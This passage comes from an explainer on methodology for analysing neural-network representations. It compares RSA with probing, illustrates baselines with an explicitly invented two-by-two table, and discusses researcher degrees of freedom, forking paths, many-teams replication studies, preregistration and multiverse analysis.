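RSA and regression can disagree about whether training helps because they treat the scale of a network's channels differently. In one participant's brain scans, Leutenegger found that RSA scored an untrained vision network 0.028 higher than the trained one, while ridge regression on the same voxels scored the trained network 0.029 higher. The regression had already standardised each channel. Standardising the channels before RSA as well put the trained network ahead by 0.015.

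### A two-by-two design

A researcher can combine the baselines by testing trained and untrained networks on both real and random labels. In the invented example below, the property is part of speech. The probe trains on ordinary text, while RSA uses 200 different words, each in its own sentence. For RSA, the random labels are many random groupings of these words with the same class sizes as the real labels, and the table gives their average score.

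| Network and labels | Probe accuracy (invented) | RSA score (invented) | Conclusion the cell supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, real | 95% | 0.30 | The probe can predict part of speech, and distances follow it |
| Trained, random | 75% | 0.00 | The probe can memorise many labels, while RSA has no such advantage |
| Untrained, real | 70% | 0.12 | The inputs and architecture produce part of both scores |
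| Untrained, random | 65% | 0.00 | Memorising could account for most of the untrained network's probe accuracy |

For the probe, selectivity is 20 points in the trained network and 5 in the untrained one. Training raised accuracy by 25 points on the real labels and 10 on the random ones. The 15-point difference suggests that training made part of speech easier to learn, beyond making words easier to identify. The exact figure is uncertain because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which leaves less room for improvement on the real labels.

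For RSA, the random labels contribute nothing to the subtraction, so the design only compares 0.30 with 0.12. A permutation test could show whether each score is above chance, but not why the untrained network scores 0.12. It may do so because it mixes each word with the one before it, and words after *the* are usually nouns.

Scoring a rival hypothesis can test this explanation. Suppose the rival's matrix gives distance 0 to two words preceded by the same word, and its score is 0.25 in the untrained network and 0.10 in the trained one. Training would then have made the distances reflect part of speech more and the preceding word less. If the rival's score had instead risen to 0.60, the higher score for part of speech might result from the overlap between the two hypotheses.

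Changing one cell can also change the conclusion. If the trained network's accuracy on random labels were 95%, the probe could not distinguish real word classes from arbitrary ones. If the untrained network's accuracy on real labels were 95%, the probe would give no evidence that training mattered, even if training had greatly changed the distances.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports a similar case. A linear classifier could recover a simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. During training, the share of the layer's variance explained by that feature kept growing long after the network had learned to output it perfectly. Probe accuracy could hardly reflect this growth, but an RSA score that weights features by their variance could.

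## How many analyses could have been reported, and what limits the choice?

A baseline tests one analysis, but the researcher has usually picked that analysis from many. Take an ordinary study that uses RSA to test whether a 12-layer language model organises words by frequency:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Coding of the hypothesis | Difference in rank, in count or in log count; common against rare | 4 |
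| Distance measure | Euclidean, cosine, correlation, Spearman | 4 |
| Comparison statistic | Pearson, Spearman, Kendall's τ-a | 3 |
| Layer | Any of the twelve | 12 |
| Stimulus set | The most common words, a random sample of the vocabulary, or a set balanced for part of speech | 3 |

Multiplying the last column gives 1,728 analyses. The distances and statistics in the table are all in current use. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, combine correlation distance with Spearman's correlation. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) combines correlation distance with Pearson's correlation and reports other metrics in an appendix, while *Features and Extra-Striate Body Area Representations of Diagnostic Body Parts in Anger and Fear Perception* combines it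 with Kendall's τ-a. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models is implicitly driven by a Concreteness Effect* (2025) uses cosine distance. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* uses Euclidean distance, which is suitable when the size of a response, as well as its pattern, may carry information.

A study that probes for part of speech has at least as many options. The classifier could be linear, or have one or two hidden layers of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, which makes seven versions. The researcher could train each version with dropout, weight decay, early stopping or no regularisation, and could choose among three tag sets from coarse to fine, 12 layers of the model and three collections of text. That makes 7 × 4 × 3 × 12 × 3 = 3,024 analyses, not counting the choice of whether to report accuracy, selectivity or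 description length.

### How often does luck produce a result?

If nothing connects the network to the hypothesis, a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive one time in twenty. With *m* independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

For 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. But analyses of the same network and the same words are not independent. If a few words fit the hypothesis by chance, they will raise the score under both cosine and correlation distance, so false positives tend to occur together. The table gives the chance of at least one false positive in 20 one-sided tests, assuming normally distributed test statistics with the same correlation between every pair.

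| Correlation between tests | At least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 5% |

Correlation between analyses concentrates the false positives, so that many studies have none and a few have hundreds. The average is still 86 for 1,728 analyses. Permuting the whole analysis, including the search, accounts for the correlation without requiring an estimate of it.

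*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested a fully random BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews. It averaged the network's vectors over each sentence and correlated the main directions of variation at every layer with the reviews' sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, although correcting for the number of tests would probably leave none significant.

A larger stimulus set reduces the scores that can arise by chance, but it doesn't help researchers decide whether to measure frequency as rank or count.

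### Where the worry comes from

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced it in *False-Positive Psychology*, which also reports an experiment on 20 students. The students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (*p* = 0.040). Simmons and colleagues obtained this impossible effect by using ordinary freedom in the analysis and not disclosing it.

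They also simulated 15,000 samples with no real effect, starting from 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one analysis reached *p* < 0.05.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test two outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
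| Drop one of three conditions, or keep them all | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The false-positive rate in the first row is lower than the 14.3% that three independent tests would give, because the two outcomes correlate at 0.5 and the third test uses their average. Each freedom has a counterpart in RSA: a researcher can choose among several distance measures, add stimuli, include optional control matrices, or leave out categories of stimuli.

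A researcher can raise the error rate without running many tests. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". If someone sees in a plot of the distances that cosine gives clearer clusters and then runs a single test with it, the results have still influenced the choice of measure.

*Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (Liu, Althoff and Heer, 2019) reports interviews with nine researchers about how they had made such decisions in their published studies. When they tried an alternative analysis, they were looking for a desired result 45% of the time and checking a decision they had already made 16% of the time. Because the sample was nine volunteers, mostly from one field, these percentages don't show how common either practice is among researchers generally. The interviewees also left results out for more ordinary reasons, such as believing that two analyses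 gave much the same answer.

### Seventy teams and one data set

The largest demonstration in neuroscience used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions and asked whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses. No two teams used the same analysis. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams answered yes. For each of three others, only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five, the share was between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average across the hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

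Before applying a significance threshold, each team had a map of the effect's strength across the brain. For every hypothesis, a large group of teams had strongly correlated maps. Teams within that group still reached different conclusions about the hypothesis. This is a reason for RSA studies to report scores and their uncertainty, not just which hypotheses passed a test.

Some of the disagreement among teams came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to the majority's, and four of those seven had used models that did not separate the response to possible gains from the response to the task as a whole.

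Later studies of this kind vary in how much the teams disagree. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups analysed brain recordings made with near-infrared light, and at least 80% of them agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, 71 teams studied a social science question, and a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative while 16.9% were significantly positive.

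### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who *preregisters* a study publishes a dated plan of the hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. This prevents the researcher from choosing an analysis based on its result, but it commits them to one analysis out of 1,728 and leaves the results of the others unknown. Even if all 70 fMRI teams had preregistered, they could still have written 70 different plans.

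Preregistration is also harder to verify for neural networks. Researchers can register a plan for a brain study before the first scan, but anyone can download BERT and try an analysis before writing the plan. A plan would be more convincing if researchers registered it before the model's release.

Five searches of arXiv and PubMed found no multiverse analysis of RSA or probing on neural networks, and no preregistered study that applied RSA to a neural network. The searches did not look separately for preregistered probing studies. Cacioli and Leutenegger each took a partial step by fixing one comparison or prediction before seeing the data.

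### Reporting every defensible analysis

In a *multiverse analysis*, the researcher lists the open decisions, finds reasonable alternatives for each, discards combinations that make no sense, and runs all the rest. A related method, specification-curve analysis, also tests the results jointly.

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) applied the method to a study that Cassee co-wrote. The original study followed 685 GitHub projects that adopted a service for automatically building and testing code. It found that after adopting it, developers commented less during code reviews but made as many changes as before. Cassee and Feldt varied nine decisions, most of them about how to divide time into periods and summarise each one, and ran 3,072 analyses.

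Only six of these analyses reproduced the original result in full. About a third failed to support at least one original claim, another third contradicted at least one original finding, and in the last third, at least one statistical model could not be fitted. Changing only the length of the periods altered the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases, and changing the number of digits kept in rounding altered it in 2%.

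The figure of six understates how well the original results held up, because a full match required the same sign and significance for all twelve coefficients. For each of the two measures of communication separately, about 20% of analyses matched. All six full matches used 45-day periods, although the original study used 30-day ones, so the new analyses may have differed from the original in some way besides the nine decisions.

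A multiverse analysis can also support a finding. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that found news outlets write more about China in countries that trade more with it. All 144 combinations of six decisions gave a positive estimate, and most of the 95% intervals excluded zero.

RSA suits this treatment because its analyses can share most of their computation. The 1,728 analyses in the first table need three runs of the network, one per stimulus set. Those runs yield 144 network matrices (three sets, 12 layers, four distances), and the researcher compares each with four hypothesis matrices using three statistics. The probe study, by contrast, would require training 3,024 classifiers.

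The results of a multiverse analysis are harder to interpret than to compute. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that a multiverse assumes every analysis in it is correct. An RSA multiverse should therefore leave out analyses with known mistakes, such as including the diagonal. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect.

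The share of analyses that succeed also depends on which options the researcher lists. If a hypothesis succeeds with cosine and correlation distance but not with Euclidean or Spearman distance, the share is half. Dropping correlation distance, which is nearly the same measure as cosine, lowers it to a third. Linde and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the analysis paths is itself a researcher degree of freedom and recommend preregistering a small set of important ones.

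Averaging over codings of the hypothesis would be a mistake for another reason. Frequency rank and raw counts gave different trends in Pythia because they correspond to different questions, and an average of the two would not answer either one.

### Choosing on some stimuli and reporting on others

A researcher can freely try different analyses on one set of stimuli if the reported score comes from another. Mehta and Bonner chose layers this way. They compared vision networks with people's judgements of how similar 1,854 kinds of object are, and found that networks trained to sort images into as few as eight broad classes matched people better than networks trained on 1,000 classes. For each network, they picked the layer with the highest RSA score on 370 of the objects and reported that layer's score on the other 1,484.

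The split removes a larger share of the data for RSA than it would for a probe, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. All 1,854 objects make 1,717,731 pairs, but the 1,484 make only 1,100,386, so keeping 80% of the objects keeps 64% of the pairs. Another 32% of the pairs join an object from one part to an object from the other, so they can't be used in either part.

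A held-out score isn't inflated by luck in the search, but it still depends on how much each hypothesis was tuned. If a researcher tries ten codings of one hypothesis and only one coding of its rival, the first may score higher on new stimuli because tuning finds real improvements as well as lucky ones. In a fair comparison, both get the same number of attempts. New stimuli that have the same confound as the original ones will still confirm the wrong answer, as with the network that represented only frequency.

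### Publishing the activations

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend sharing data, code and the maps on which each conclusion is based, so that others can rerun the analysis in their own way. The equivalent for RSA is to publish the stimuli, the hypothesis matrices and the network's matrices. With 500 words, one matrix takes up about half a megabyte, so four distance measures at 12 layers take up 24 megabytes. For a network with 768 units per layer, the activations take up only 18 megabytes, and readers can use them to compute any distance measure.

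Mehta and Bonner released all their analysis code and the class labels they trained on, and promised a database of the results behind every figure. Readers can use such releases to test analyses the researchers never tried, but the releases may not show which ones they ran and dropped, because analysis scripts do not always keep their full history, as Liu and colleagues found.

### What can accuracy decide?

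Researchers can use held-out accuracy to make some of a probe's open choices. Always using the classifier and regularisation with the highest validation accuracy reduces the 28 combinations in the count above to one, leaving 108 analyses instead of 3,024. Pimentel and colleagues' argument for using the best available probe supports this kind of rule.

In RSA, by contrast, two codings of word frequency are different hypotheses. If one scores 0.2 and the other 0.3, the second fits the distances better, but it is not a more precise measurement of the same thing. A researcher who picks it for its score has used the result to choose which question to ask.

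Researchers can't use a probe's accuracy to choose the labels, because coarse tags are easier to predict than fine ones whatever the network represents. They also disagree about whether accuracy is the right criterion for choosing a probe. Among Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes, the most accurate has a hidden layer, but the most selective is linear.

The advantage of a hypothesis matrix is instead that people can read it. Papadimitriou and Prince describe hypothesis-driven RSA as translating theories into interpretable matrices, and the rule behind their part-of-speech matrix fits in one sentence. A linguist who disagrees with the order of the distances in their combined matrix can change it and recalculate the score. Nobody can dispute the 814,045 parameters of a probe with 768 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 45 possible tags in this way, although the probe's labels are as open to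 criticism as the matrix.

But readers can only criticise the matrices a paper includes. If a researcher tried four codings of frequency and published one, the published matrix is the same as if they had started with only that hypothesis.
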